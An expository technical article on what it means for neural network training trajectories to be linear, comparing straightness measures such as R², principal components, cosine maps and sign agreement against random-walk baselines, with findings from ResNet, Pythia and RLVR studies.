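# Linear training trajectories in neural networks, and what they allow one to predict

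## What does it mean for training to be linear?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from some initial weights and changes them all slightly, thousands or millions of times, until the network does its task well. The weights at each step form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, or billions of dimensions for a large language model. The sequence of these vectors forms a path through the space, called the network's training trajectory.

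Researchers in several fields have reported that something about neural network training is linear. There is no obvious reason for the weights to follow a simple path, since a network's output depends on them in a complicated, nonlinear way and the training examples arrive in random order. Some researchers mean that the weights move in a straight line at a constant speed. Others mean that networks whose weights lie on the straight line between those of two trained networks also work well, that the network behaves like a much simpler linear model, or that its outputs change by the same amount at every step. A training run can satisfy one of these claims and violate another, and each claim, if true, would permit a different shortcut.

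### The vocabulary of training

Write θ for the vector of all the weights. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. A gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero, which turns the sequence into a smooth curve called gradient flow, with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) note in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that gradient flow often approximates real training well when the step size is reasonable.

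Calculating the gradient over all the data takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step. This adds noise to every step. The drift is the part of the updates that remains when the noise averages out.

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Because of this division, multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a hundred doesn't change its steps. The division also keeps each step to roughly the learning rate η or less. A weight whose gradient never changes moves by about η in the same direction at every step.

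Studies of training trajectories mostly rely on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models. The early checkpoints double in step number (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and the later ones are 10,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Checkpoints don't show how the weights change between those steps.

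Language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model might follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example answers, so that it replies "Paris". In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A program checks them, for instance by comparing the final result of a calculation with the right one, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

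LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, whose product is added to that matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Four claims under one name

The most literal claim is that the weights are linear in time. For some fixed vector v,

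θₜ ≈ θ₀ + t·v

Training is linear if the weights move along a straight line and do so at a constant rate. If they stay on the line but speed up or slow down, then θₜ ≈ θ₀ + c(t)·v, where c(t) is not proportional to t. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two properties separately. It first tests whether each weight matrix stays close to a single line through its starting value, which is called a rank-1 trajectory, and then whether the distance along that line grows in proportion to the number of steps. The "rank" in LoRA instead describes the change to one matrix at one checkpoint, so a LoRA run need not follow a straight path.

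Another claim concerns the loss and leaves time out altogether. Take two checkpoints θ_A and θ_B, mix their weights in varying proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture:

ℓ(α) = L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B), with α going from 0 to 1

Training may never have come near these mixtures. If θ_A is the start of a run and θ_B its end, the claim is that ℓ falls steadily along the line. If both are trained networks, the claim is that ℓ(α) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B), meaning there is no loss barrier between them.

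Then there is the linear regime. Here the network's output f for an input x is nearly linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient in this formula is the gradient of the output, computed once at the start of training. The right-hand side is the linearised model, which is linear in the weights but can still be a very complicated function of x. In this regime the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the output gradients at two inputs, stays fixed during training.

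Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that any smooth model follows its linearised version for the first few steps. They reserve the name "lazy training" for runs in which the two stay close until training stops. A useful network need not be in this regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining how networks learn features of their data.

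Finally, the outputs themselves may be linear in time:

f(x; θₜ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + t·g(x)

where g(x) is a fixed rate of change for each input. For a language model the natural output to follow is the log-probability of a token in some fixed text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report that both the weights and these log-probabilities move almost linearly during RLVR, and they recognise that the one does not follow from the other. A layer multiplies its weight matrix W by an input x that comes from the layers below. If both change linearly, the product is

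(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW x₀ + W₀Δx) + t²ΔWΔx

and the last term is quadratic in time. In the layer they examined this term was negligible. That is a measurement, and a run with larger changes could come out differently.

In optimisation theory, an algorithm "converges linearly" if its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Chizat and colleagues use the phrase in this sense. The error decays exponentially, so weights that converge linearly do not change linearly in time.

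### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and two outputs, √10·x and y, which both have a target of zero. Half the squared error is then ½(10x² + y²), which has ten times as much curvature along x as along y. The outputs are exactly linear in the weights, so the model is always in the linear regime. Gradient flow from (1, 1) gives x = e^(−10t) and y = e^(−t).

| Time t | Weights (x, y) | Loss | Heading, in degrees away from the x-axis |
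|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 5.50 | 6 |
| 0.1 | (0.37, 0.90) | 1.09 | 14 |
| 0.3 | (0.05, 0.74) | 0.29 | 56 |
| 1 | (0.00, 0.37) | 0.07 | 90 |

The path runs almost parallel to the x-axis at first, then turns nearly 90 degrees. Neither the weights nor the outputs are linear in time. However, the loss on the straight line from (1, 1) to the minimum at (0, 0) is 5.5(1 − α)², which decreases all the way to the minimum. So two of the four claims hold exactly in this example, and the other two fail badly.

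The four meanings are partly connected. A linear model with a convex loss such as squared error has no loss barriers, because the loss is convex along every line. If the outputs are linear in the weights and the weights are linear in time, the outputs are also linear in time. But the bowl shows that a model in the linear regime need not follow a straight path, although that is the connection people are most tempted to assume.

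Conversely, a straight training path does not imply that the network is in the linear regime. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each can output the product of its weights, ab, which is nonlinear in them. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The two gradients are equal whenever a = b, so gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) follows a straight line to (1, 1). The true output there is 1, but the model linearised at the starting point predicts 0.19. The speed along this line roughly quadruples before it falls towards zero. The same network also has a loss barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which both fit the target perfectly. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is zero and the loss is ½.

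Whether training follows a straight path depends on the optimiser as well as the network. Suppose we use Adam instead of gradient flow on the bowl from earlier. While x equals y, the gradient for x is ten times that for y, but Adam cancels the factor of ten. The two weights therefore stay equal and the path is straight, ignoring a tiny constant in Adam's denominator. This argument relies on the steep direction coinciding with one of the weights, so it fails if we rotate the bowl by 30 degrees.

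Whether training is linear also depends on the shape of the loss. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes "river valley" losses, which have steep sides and a gentle slope along the bottom, and gives the simple example ½γx₁² − x₂. Under gradient flow, x₁ decays toward zero while x₂ grows at a constant rate, because the slope along the river is constant. After a short bend, the weights therefore change linearly with time. In general a river can curve, and then the weights don't follow a straight line.

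Noise might make a real network's training path look straight, although the symmetry that kept the two-layer example straight will not. Suppose each update is a small fixed drift plus a large random part that is independent at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the drift adds up to 10,000 times its size but the noise to only about 100 times, so the path can look straight over the whole run even if individual steps are erratic. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind for RLVR, in which noisy rewards obscure the finer learning signals and leave one stable direction.

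The assumption that the drift is fixed can fail, because the drift is itself a gradient, and in a nonlinear network it can change direction as the weights move. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) finds that, in the language models it studied, the change at any one time occupies only a few directions, but these directions shift as training goes on.

### What each claim would allow

If the weights are linear in time, one can skip training steps. Two checkpoints, at steps t₀ and t₁, fix the line, and a later checkpoint at step t′ follows by arithmetic:

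θ(t′) = θ(t₀) + β(θ(t₁) − θ(t₀)), with β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

This is weight extrapolation, and it needs no gradients. Wei and colleagues use a refined version to predict the weights at step 1,000 of an RLVR run from the first 50 steps. Simple extrapolation fails immediately on the bowl. Extending the straight line between the weights at t = 0 and t = 0.1 to t = 0.3 gives (−0.90, 0.71), where the loss is 4.27. That is worse than stopping at t = 0.1, where the loss is 1.09, while real training to t = 0.3 lowers it to 0.29.

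If a model's outputs change linearly over training time, one can extrapolate later outputs from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues run two checkpoints side by side and extrapolate from their scores for the next token. This predicts what a later model would write, but doesn't produce a later model that can be trained further.

If loss stays low along the straight line between two networks, people can average their weights to get a working model. The average is the midpoint of the line, α = ½. If there is no barrier, its loss is no higher than the mean of the two networks' losses, and it may be lower than either. If there is a barrier, the average can be much worse than both networks. For example, the two perfect solutions of the ab network average to a network that outputs zero. Averaging doesn't help forecast a training run, because it requires both endpoints of the line to exist already.

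The linear regime offers the most. For squared error, and with at least as many weights as it takes to fit the data, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the end point of the linearised run in closed form. With plain gradient flow it is

θ_end = θ₀ + Φ⁺(y − f(θ₀))

Here y lists the correct answers, f(θ₀) is the untrained network's outputs on the same examples, and Φ is the gradients of those outputs at the start of training. Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, which gives the smallest change in weights that fits every example. With a million examples and a billion weights, Φ has 10¹⁵ entries, so any practical use has to approximate it. The formula does not depend on the shape of the path. For the bowl, it gives (0, 0), the exact result of training, using only the gradients at (1, 1).

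## How is straightness measured, and how straight would a random path look?

No training run is perfectly linear in time, so researchers measure how close each one comes. They mostly look at how well a line fits each weight over time, how much of the path's variation lies along one direction, how closely displacements at different steps agree in direction, and how far the weights end up from where they started compared with the total distance they travelled. These measurements mean little unless they are compared with those for a random path.

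The usual model of a random path is a driftless random walk, in which each update is independent of the earlier ones and zero on average. Past updates don't help predict the next one, yet the walk scores well on most measures of straightness. Scores below without a source are original calculations that assume updates of a constant typical size, equally spaced checkpoints, and many more weights than checkpoints.

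### Fitting a line to each weight

For a weight with values w₁, …, wₙ at n checkpoints, least squares gives the best-fitting line ŵ = a + bt, and

R² = 1 − Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² / Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²

where w̄ is the weight's average value. R² is 1 if the weight changes by the same amount at every step, and 0 if the line fits no better than a constant. Wang and colleagues compute it for every trainable weight and treat values above 0.7 as strongly linear. They exclude weights that never change, for which R² is undefined. A weight that jumps once, at a random moment, stays in the count and scores 0.5 on average.

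If the n values were independent noise, R² would average 1/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 100 checkpoints. But each checkpoint contains all the updates before it, so neighbouring values are close together. Economic series such as prices and output have the same problem. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44. The length of the series doesn't matter, because a random walk looks statistically the same at every scale. They also found that the usual significance tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. A standard correction for autocorrelation removed only part of the bias. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, later studied the large-sample theory of such regressions, which earlier researchers had mostly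 explored by simulation.

The R² of driftless walks varies widely around the average. The median is about 0.43, and about a quarter of walks exceed 0.7. The median of 0.426 that Wang and colleagues report for SFT is therefore about what random wandering would produce, whereas their medians for RLVR, all above 0.7, are well above it. This comparison assumes that the weights wander separately. If one random motion moved them all together, about a quarter of runs would have a median above 0.7 by luck, so the RLVR result is more convincing because Wang and colleagues tested 12 configurations instead of one.

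Another measure, the pooled R², sums the explained variation and the total variation across all weights, then divides the first sum by the second. For a driftless random walk it is 0.6. This is higher than the average of 0.44 for individual weights because the weights that vary most also tend to fit a straight line best.

### One direction for the whole path

One can also look for a single direction that describes the path of all the weights together. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average checkpoint from every checkpoint and finds the direction along which the results vary most. This direction is the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how close the path is to a straight line. Each checkpoint's position along it is called a coefficient, and the coefficients show how steadily the weights move in that direction.

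*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that in a long driftless walk through many dimensions, the k-th principal component has a 6/(π²k²) share of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first 12 components account for about 95%, even though the walk can move in thousands of directions. The result still holds if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as long as it covers many more directions than there are steps.

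Wei and colleagues use a variant of this method, applying a singular value decomposition to displacements from the starting weights without subtracting the average. This changes the baseline, which can be derived in a few steps.

1. Rescale time to run from 0 to 1. In many dimensions, independent updates are almost perpendicular. The inner product of the displacements at times s and t therefore comes only from the updates they share, which makes it proportional to min(s, t).
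2. If a component has coefficient u(t) and variance λ, then ∫₀¹ min(s, t) u(s) ds = λu(t).
3. Differentiating twice gives λu″ = −u, with u(0) = 0 and u′(1) = 0. The solutions are u = sin((k − ½)πt), with λ = 1/((k − ½)²π²).
4. The total variance is ∫₀¹ t dt = ½. The first component has λ = 4/π², so its share is 8/π², or about 81%.
5. Its coefficient is sin(πt/2), a quarter of a sine wave. Regressing this curve on time gives an R² of about 0.958.

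Subtracting the average first changes the conditions in step 3 to u′(0) = u′(1) = 0, and the first coefficient is then cos(πt), as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found. This coefficient has variance ½ and covariance −2/π² with time, and the variance of time is 1/12. The R² is therefore (4/π⁴)/(1/24) = 96/π⁴, or about 0.986.

A driftless walk therefore appears to have a dominant direction and to move along it at an almost constant speed. This happens because the direction is calculated from the whole path, as the combination of weights with the largest, slowest swing. The R² of a component is therefore not comparable with the R² of individual weights. Wei and colleagues nevertheless regard their R² of above 0.98 for the component in most weight matrices as a stronger regularity than the 0.7 that Wang and colleagues found for most individual weights. A driftless walk would show the same kind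 of gap, with 0.958 for the component and 0.44 for the average weight.

An R² above 0.98 is still higher than the 0.958 expected of a driftless walk, which is some evidence of drift. The variance share is weaker evidence. In the one weight matrix for which Wei and colleagues give figures, the first component holds 81.4% of the variance of the first five, compared with 84.5% in a driftless walk. They describe components 2 to 5 as noisier and less monotonic, but in a driftless walk these components would also rise and fall, as sine waves of increasing frequency.

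### Directions and distances

The displacement at step t is D_t = θ_t − θ₀. On a straight path, the cosine between any two displacements is 1. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) compute the cosine for every pair of checkpoints, display the results as a grid, and average them into a score called mean directional similarity.

In a driftless walk, the displacement D_t at step t is the earlier displacement D_s plus later updates that are almost perpendicular to D_s. Squared length grows in proportion to time, so the cosine between D_s and D_t is s/√(st) = √(s/t). The displacement halfway through the run therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with the final displacement. Over all pairs of steps, s/t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average cosine is 2/3.

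Singh and colleagues derive the more general formula √(H_s/H_t), where H_t is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step t. A falling learning rate makes a random walk look straighter. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 for 90 passes through its data and cut the learning rate tenfold after passes 30 and 60. A driftless walk on this schedule hardly moves after pass 30, so the cosine between its displacements at passes 30 and 90 is 0.995, compared with 0.58 at a constant learning rate. The average over all pairs rises from 0.67 to about 0.81. When they compared the real network with a random walk whose steps shrank in a similar way, the network's displacements were much more closely aligned with one another than the walk's.

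Some of their scores use cosines between weight vectors rather than between displacements. These scores depend heavily on where training starts. Two ResNet-50s with independent random starting weights have a cosine of 0.374 before training, mainly because both contain scale parameters that start at 1. If a network's weights barely change during training, their cosine with the starting weights stays near 1, whatever the shape of the path.

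The ratio of net displacement to path length is 1 for a straight path and 1/√n for a driftless walk, where n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. The number of training steps doesn't affect the ratio for a driftless walk, because path length is measured in straight lines from one checkpoint to the next. The same walk therefore has a ratio of 0.1 with 100 intervals and 0.45 with five. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) compute this ratio over windows of five checkpoints. They also measure sign agreement, the fraction of weights whose latest movement has the same sign as their movement over a later interval. For a driftless walk, sign agreement is 50%.

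*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) compares each weight's displacement from its starting value with the total distance it travelled during training. Weights that drifted at random would have travelled far but ended close to where they started. No weights did this, and displacement grew in proportion to distance. The absence of such weights is better evidence of directed movement than the proportionality, because weights with larger updates also have both more distance and more displacement in a random walk.

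### Adding a drift

Now suppose that each weight has a fixed drift μ per step, plus independent noise of typical size σ. The ratio of accumulated drift to accumulated noise after T steps,

a = μ√T/σ

determines how straight the path looks. The pooled R² is (a² + 1.2)/(a² + 2), the cosine between the displacements halfway and at the end is √((a² + 1)/(a² + 2)), and the ratio of net displacement to path length is √((a² + 1)/(a² + n)). The table measures the first component from the starting weights.

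| Drift relative to noise, a | Pooled R² of the weights | Share of first component | R² of its coefficient | Cosine, halfway and end | Displacement over path length, 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.958 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.990 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.71 |

The R² of the first component is the least informative column, because it already reaches 0.98 at a ≈ 0.66, when the drift over the whole run is still smaller than the accumulated noise. The ratio of displacement to path length has the most room to rise, and it can still distinguish a strong drift from a very strong one.

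Length alone can make a run look more linear, because *a* grows with √T. If the drift is 1% of the noise at each step and keeps its direction, *a* is 1 after 10,000 steps and 10 after a million, and the pooled R² rises from 0.73 to 0.99.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long random walk with constant drift, the first principal component captures the drift and the other components behave as in a driftless walk. They looked for this pattern in a version of ResNet-50 trained for 150,000 steps. They recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and randomly projected the roughly 25 million weights onto 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger, particularly at the end of training. They concluded that the network moves in a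 consistent direction over long spans while also following something like a random walk.

Real training also differs from a free random walk because the loss pulls the weights back towards a minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this as a random walk in a bowl. The walk behaves like a free one until the pull balances the noise at a certain distance from the minimum, and the weights then wander around a sphere at that distance. If the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow directions dominate the PCA because the pull has not yet taken effect in them. The random-walk baseline therefore remains relevant on a curved loss surface. When they trained a linear image classifier, its trajectory looked more directed than a random walk at first, but resembled a random walk in a bowl by the middle of training.

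### Few checkpoints and averaged checkpoints

The baselines above are for many checkpoints, and random walks score higher with only a few. Two checkpoints always give an R² of 1. With three, the R² of a weight in a driftless walk averages 0.63, and 54% of weights exceed 0.7. In PCA on three checkpoints of such a walk, the first component explains 75% of the variance, and its coefficient is exactly linear in time. A study with few checkpoints should calculate its baseline for that number, for example by simulating random walks and saving them at the same steps.

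Averaging the weights over many steps, which researchers sometimes do to reduce noise, also makes a path look straighter. Suppose each saved point is the average of a separate block of steps in a driftless walk. An update partway through a block shifts that block's average partially and the next block's average fully, so it contributes to two successive displacements. Their correlation is therefore ¼ instead of zero. Wang, Tang and Qi convert a correlation ρ into sign agreement with the formula 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which here gives 58% agreement between successive intervals instead of 50%. The ratio of displacement to path length also rises by about 22%. Overlapping averages have a stronger effect.

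Fitting with many variables can also produce a high R². *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the main direction of each weight matrix's change at each checkpoint and uses it to fit the model's accuracy by partial least squares, a method that finds combinations of variables that vary together with a target. Some matrices reach an R² close to 1, which the paper treats as a sign of a fixed linear relationship. But the same method, applied to the positions of a random walk without drift in many dimensions, would fit a steadily rising accuracy with an R² of about 0.99 using a single combination.

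### Tests that a random walk fails

Most of the measures so far compare quantities that share some of the same updates. D_t contains D_s, for example, and a fitted line is compared with the same points used to fit it. A driftless walk scores badly when its earlier updates are used to predict later ones. The cosine between the displacements over the first and second halves of a run is zero for a driftless walk of any length. It is 0.5 if drift and noise are equally large within each half, and 0.9 if the drift is three times as large as the noise.

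Sign agreement works in the same way, although it depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose again that the drift is 1% of the noise at each step. Between single steps, sign agreement is almost exactly 50%. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the latest movement has the same sign as the movement over the next five intervals 56% of the time. If the weights only jitter around a fixed point, a downward movement usually follows an upward one, and agreement falls to one third. Wang, Tang and Qi found agreement below 50% for the large weight matrices of a small Pythia model in pretraining.

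Wang, Tang and Qi also measure how much of the coming displacement lies within the space spanned by the last five updates, and compare groups of weights with randomly reshuffled groups. Such a baseline can shift. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000 of the Pythia run, in one part of the attention layers, the number of groups that beat the baseline fell from 51 to 3, though the groups' own scores hardly changed. This is probably because about 1% of the weights, which had unusually large updates, were moving together and dominated the reshuffled groups.

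The most direct test of linearity in time is to forecast a later checkpoint that played no part in the fit. The forecast should be compared with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the weights stay where they are. Suppose we observe training up to step T₁ and extend the line from θ₀ through θ(T₁) to step kT₁. For each weight in a driftless walk, the expected squared errors are

- extrapolating: (k − 1)²σ²T₁ + (k − 1)σ²T₁ = k(k − 1)σ²T₁
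- assuming no change: (k − 1)σ²T₁

Without drift, the expected error of extrapolation is therefore k times that of assuming no change. Adding a drift leaves the expected error of extrapolation unchanged, because the line already contains the drift, but adds (k − 1)²μ²T₁² to the error of assuming no change. Extrapolation has the lower expected error exactly when μ√T₁/σ is greater than 1, that is, when the drift during the observed part of the run exceeds the noise. This condition does not depend on how far ahead one forecasts.

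One can also run the predicted model and measure its performance, as Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues do. This gives most weight to the errors that affect behaviour. The predicted model should at least beat the last checkpoint used in the forecast, since that checkpoint is available without forecasting. Extrapolating a random walk without drift would not improve on that checkpoint, except by luck.

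However, better performance doesn't prove that training would have reached the predicted weights. The early updates may point in a useful direction, and going further along it may help even if real training later turns or slows down. Testing linearity in time requires fixing the target step in advance and comparing the predicted model with the real one at that step.

The choice of checkpoints used to compute the direction also matters. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues compute the main direction of each weight matrix from all 500 steps of a run. Checkpoints rebuilt using only that direction keep nearly all of the gain in accuracy, so the direction contains most of what matters for the task. This result is not a forecast, unlike their extrapolations from the first part of a run, because the later checkpoints helped to determine the direction.

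## Do the weights move in a straight line in ordinary training and pretraining?

When a network trains from random starting weights, the weights usually move in a discernible overall direction over long stretches of training. Their shorter movements are much less regular, and in the large weight matrices of a language model, these partly cancel out.

### Maps of whole runs

Singh and colleagues call their grid of cosines between weight vectors a trajectory map. A relative trajectory map uses displacements from the starting weights instead.

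Their main example is the ResNet-50 run from the previous section, which made 90 passes (epochs) through the ImageNet photo collection. The cosines between its weight vectors at different checkpoints average 0.764. The map of these cosines has three blocks of similar checkpoints, which begin where the learning rate drops. A random walk with the same learning rates would produce such blocks too.

The average cosine depends heavily on two standard settings: momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous steps to each new one, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Turning off momentum raises the average cosine from 0.764 to 0.901 and lowers accuracy from about 76% to 72.6%. Turning off weight decay gives a cosine of 0.931 and an accuracy of 70.9%, and turning off both gives 0.979 and 68.7%. Momentum therefore goes with more turning here, although one might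 have expected it to keep the weights on course.

These cosines are also close to 1 when the weights barely leave their starting point, so the relative maps are better evidence about straightness. Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at five strengths of weight decay with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient. The average cosine between displacements was 0.900 without decay, fell to 0.807 at a strength of 0.1, and rose to 0.985 at a strength of 1. The network trained at 0.1 was the most accurate of the five, at 75.5%. The network trained at 1 had the straightest path but reached only 50.5%, probably because the decay was so strong that it pulled the weights almost directly towards zero.

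If the AdamW runs cut the learning rate in the same way as the first ResNet-50 run, the best network's path was no straighter by this measure than a random walk without drift, which would score about 0.81.

For language models, Singh and colleagues mapped 39 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models. The average cosine between weight vectors rises from 0.650 for the model with 14 million weights to 0.815 for the one with 12 billion. They suggest that scale regularises the path, but their own appendix contains a simpler explanation:

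1. In a layer that is n units wide, each output is a sum of n terms. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of about 1/√n, which keeps the sum moderate.
2. The changes that training makes are not random. Their n contributions to an output add up in the same direction, so each change can be no larger than about 1/n without making the outputs explode.
3. Relative to the starting weights, the changes therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the network gets wider.

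Suppose that training a network 512 units wide moves the weights perpendicular to the starting vector, by a distance equal to that vector's length. The cosine between the first and last weights is then 0.71. In a network 5,120 units wide, the displacement would be about 0.32 times the length of the starting vector, and the cosine would be 0.95. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the path, so the Pythia scores are not evidence that larger models train along straighter paths.

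The maps do show when different parts of a network settle. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, the attention matrices of the middle layers reach their final direction later than those of the early and late layers. This difference disappears in models with about a billion weights.

### How early the direction settles

In ResNet-20, a smaller image classifier, the weights change direction a lot early in training and much less afterwards. Their cosine similarity with the final weights rises from about 0.3 at the start to about 0.9 by epoch 40 of 160.

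Singh and colleagues tested whether the later changes matter. Partway through training, they froze everything in the network except the scales and shifts in its normalisation layers, which keep the signals between layers in a standard range. These scales and shifts are 1,376 numbers, or 0.5% of the network. Training them alone from the start gave an accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. Freezing the rest at epoch 40 gave an accuracy within 2% of ordinary training, and freezing it at epoch 80 gave one within 1%. On ImageNet, freezing most of ResNet-50 at epoch 60 of 90 gave 73.2%, compared with about 76% for ordinary training.

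Most weights can therefore be frozen well before the end of training with little loss of accuracy. This does not imply that weights that keep training continue in the same direction. Wang, Tang and Qi similarly summarise the 2025 version of the work, *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, as finding that the overall direction settles early while the path continues to oscillate at finer scales.

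### Predicting the next few movements

Wang, Tang and Qi look at a finer scale. They trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with six optimiser settings each (30 runs), and saved the weights after each of the 50 epochs. For language models, they used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. In both cases they measured sign agreement between the weights' latest movement and their movement over the next five intervals.

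Biases (constants added to a layer's outputs) and normalisation weights are more predictable than the large matrices. Their sign agreement was higher in 29 of 32 comparisons. When Wang, Tang and Qi instead made forecasts with a small linear model fitted to the last five updates, the biases and normalisation weights were more predictable in all 32. They were also more predictable at all 123 points examined in the training of six Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights.

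However, these predictable weights are a tiny part of a network. The 70-million-weight Pythia model has 40,960 of them, or 0.06%. Pythia's training recipe also exempts them from weight decay, so their role in the network may not be the only reason for the difference.

In the large matrices, sign agreement fell below the 50% expected from a random walk without drift, to 42.6% in the 70-million-weight model and 42.4% in the 160-million-weight model. Under the usual normal approximation, 42.6% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.23 between a movement and the movement that follows. In the 410-million-weight model, agreement stayed at about 44% from step 60,000 to step 85,000 and then rose to 48% or 49%.

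Image classifiers were more predictable, particularly early in training. With sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss, agreement in two vision transformers fell from about 72% at the start to 60% by epoch 40. In a ResNet, it fell from 65% to 52%. With Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of an update across directions, agreement in a vision transformer stayed near 50%.

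Weight decay had the largest effect. At the strongest setting it raised agreement to nearly 90%, because it adds a slow, steady pull towards zero. This is compatible with the trajectory maps, in which weight decay is associated with more turning, because a steady pull makes the next movement easier to predict but can still turn the weight vector a long way over a whole run. More momentum slightly lowered agreement.

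Within each architecture, the optimisers with more predictable weight movements, as measured by sign agreement, tended to produce less accurate networks, with a median rank correlation of −0.71. The optimisers had reached different losses after 50 epochs, which confounds this comparison. The weight-decay runs give a cleaner comparison because they change only one setting. Raising the decay from 0.001 to 0.002 made the movements more predictable and lowered the accuracy from 75.5% to 70.7%.

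Some parts of the large matrices are predictable for a while. Wang, Tang and Qi divided the matrices into groups that match the network's structure, such as attention heads, and found that about 6% of the groups moved within the span of their last five updates far more than chance would predict. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, they also examined single rows of the matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values. At step 84,000, 42% of the rows in one layer had at least half of the squared length of their next displacement within the span of their last five updates. Across all layers, the share of such rows stayed between 4% and 5%. These bursts of predictability moved from layer to layer, so a method that exploited them would have to keep locating them.

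In a small experiment, Wang, Tang and Qi tested whether the distinction between weight types is useful in practice. While training two vision transformers, they periodically replaced weights with forecasts that had passed a consistency check. With all weights eligible, they replaced about 24% and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 0.9 points when they limited replacement to biases, normalisation weights and similar vectors, although they then replaced fewer than 1% of weights. They used three random seeds and one plain optimiser, and did not count the computation needed to make the forecasts.

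### How reversing steps can add up to a straight path

Reversals like those in Pythia can coexist with the long-range order in the trajectory maps. Singh and colleagues found both in one ResNet-50 run. Soon after the start, the angle between the displacements of successive epochs became obtuse, so each epoch partly undid the previous one's movement. The angle became acute again after each cut in the learning rate.

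The valley-shaped loss ½γx₁² − x₂ from earlier behaves this way. With γ = 100, a starting point of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.02, every step flips x₁ between 1 and −1 and adds 0.02 to x₂. Successive steps point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. But after 1,000 steps the weights have moved to (1, 20), and the displacements over the first and second 500 steps are identical.

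The oscillation across this valley does not grow as long as the learning rate is at most 2/γ. Real networks often train close to this limit. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays near that value. They call this the edge of stability. Singh and colleagues use it to explain the obtuse angles. They also show that for a quadratic loss, momentum and weight decay both lower the learning rate at which successive steps can start to oppose each other.

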